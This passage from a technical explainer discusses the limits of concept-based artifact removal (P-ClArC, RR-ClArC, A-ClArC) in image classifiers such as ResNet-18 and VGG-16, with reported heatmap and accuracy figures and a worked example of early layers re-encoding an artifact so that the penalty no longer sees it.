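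A single direction may then not be enough to remove the artifact. Even with CAVs from paired images, P-ClArC reduced the share of the heatmap on the pasted reflection only from 24 to 19 percent for ResNet-18 and from 22 to 19 percent for EfficientNet-B0. For VGG-16, the share fell from 46 to 21 percent. These values may overstate how much the models still rely on the reflection, because a heatmap may put some relevance on those pixels even if the model ignores reflections. Still, *Reactive Model Correction* acknowledges that suppressing one direction is not always enough.

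The same paper contains the mathematics for removing several directions at once. With the CAVs as the columns of a matrix V and z as the mean of the clean activations, the projection is

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z).

Bareeva and colleagues use it for several artifacts, but it would work equally well for several variants of a single artifact. The natural extension of RR-ClArC sums one squared penalty per direction, Σⱼ (g · hⱼ)². A-ClArC could pick a variant at random for each image. Both extensions need labels that separate the variants, or a clustering step that finds them.

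Correcting for more directions also suppresses more of the useful features. When Bareeva and colleagues projected out ten background objects at once in their ten-class bird data, clean accuracy fell from 93 to 4 percent for ResNet-18, from 92 to 5 for VGG-16 and from 87 to 11 for EfficientNet-B0. Random guessing would give 10 percent. Fine-tuning lets the head adapt, so RR-ClArC and A-ClArC should lose less accuracy, but each added direction still leaves them fewer features to use.

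### When the early layers move

A correct CAV can also become wrong during training if the layers up to it are not frozen. RR-ClArC then has the same loophole as A-ClArC. Suppose the early layers learn to output (s + 1.5r, r) instead of (s, r), and the head uses only the first value. The scores and the classification loss are the same as in the biased model, but the gradient is now (1, 0), so the penalty along h = (0, 1) drops from 2.25 to zero. A real ruler still adds 3 to the score, but it now moves the activations by (3, 2), which has a cosine of only 0.55 with the old CAV.

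Anders and colleagues raised a general form of this concern before RR-ClArC existed. Other researchers had shown that a network's explanations can change arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same, so a penalty on explanations cannot guarantee that the model has changed what it relies on. Freezing the early layers rules out one way this could happen, because the head cannot alter how the activations encode the ruler.

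Freezing the weights may not be enough in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 because they contain batch-normalization layers. These layers rescale activations using running averages, which common software keeps updating during training unless the user turns this off.

Anyone who trains the early layers would have to re-estimate the CAV at regular intervals. In the example, the new difference of means would be (3, 2). Its product with the gradient would be 3, the same as for the original model with the difference of means (0, 2), so the penalty would be as large as it was before the layers changed.
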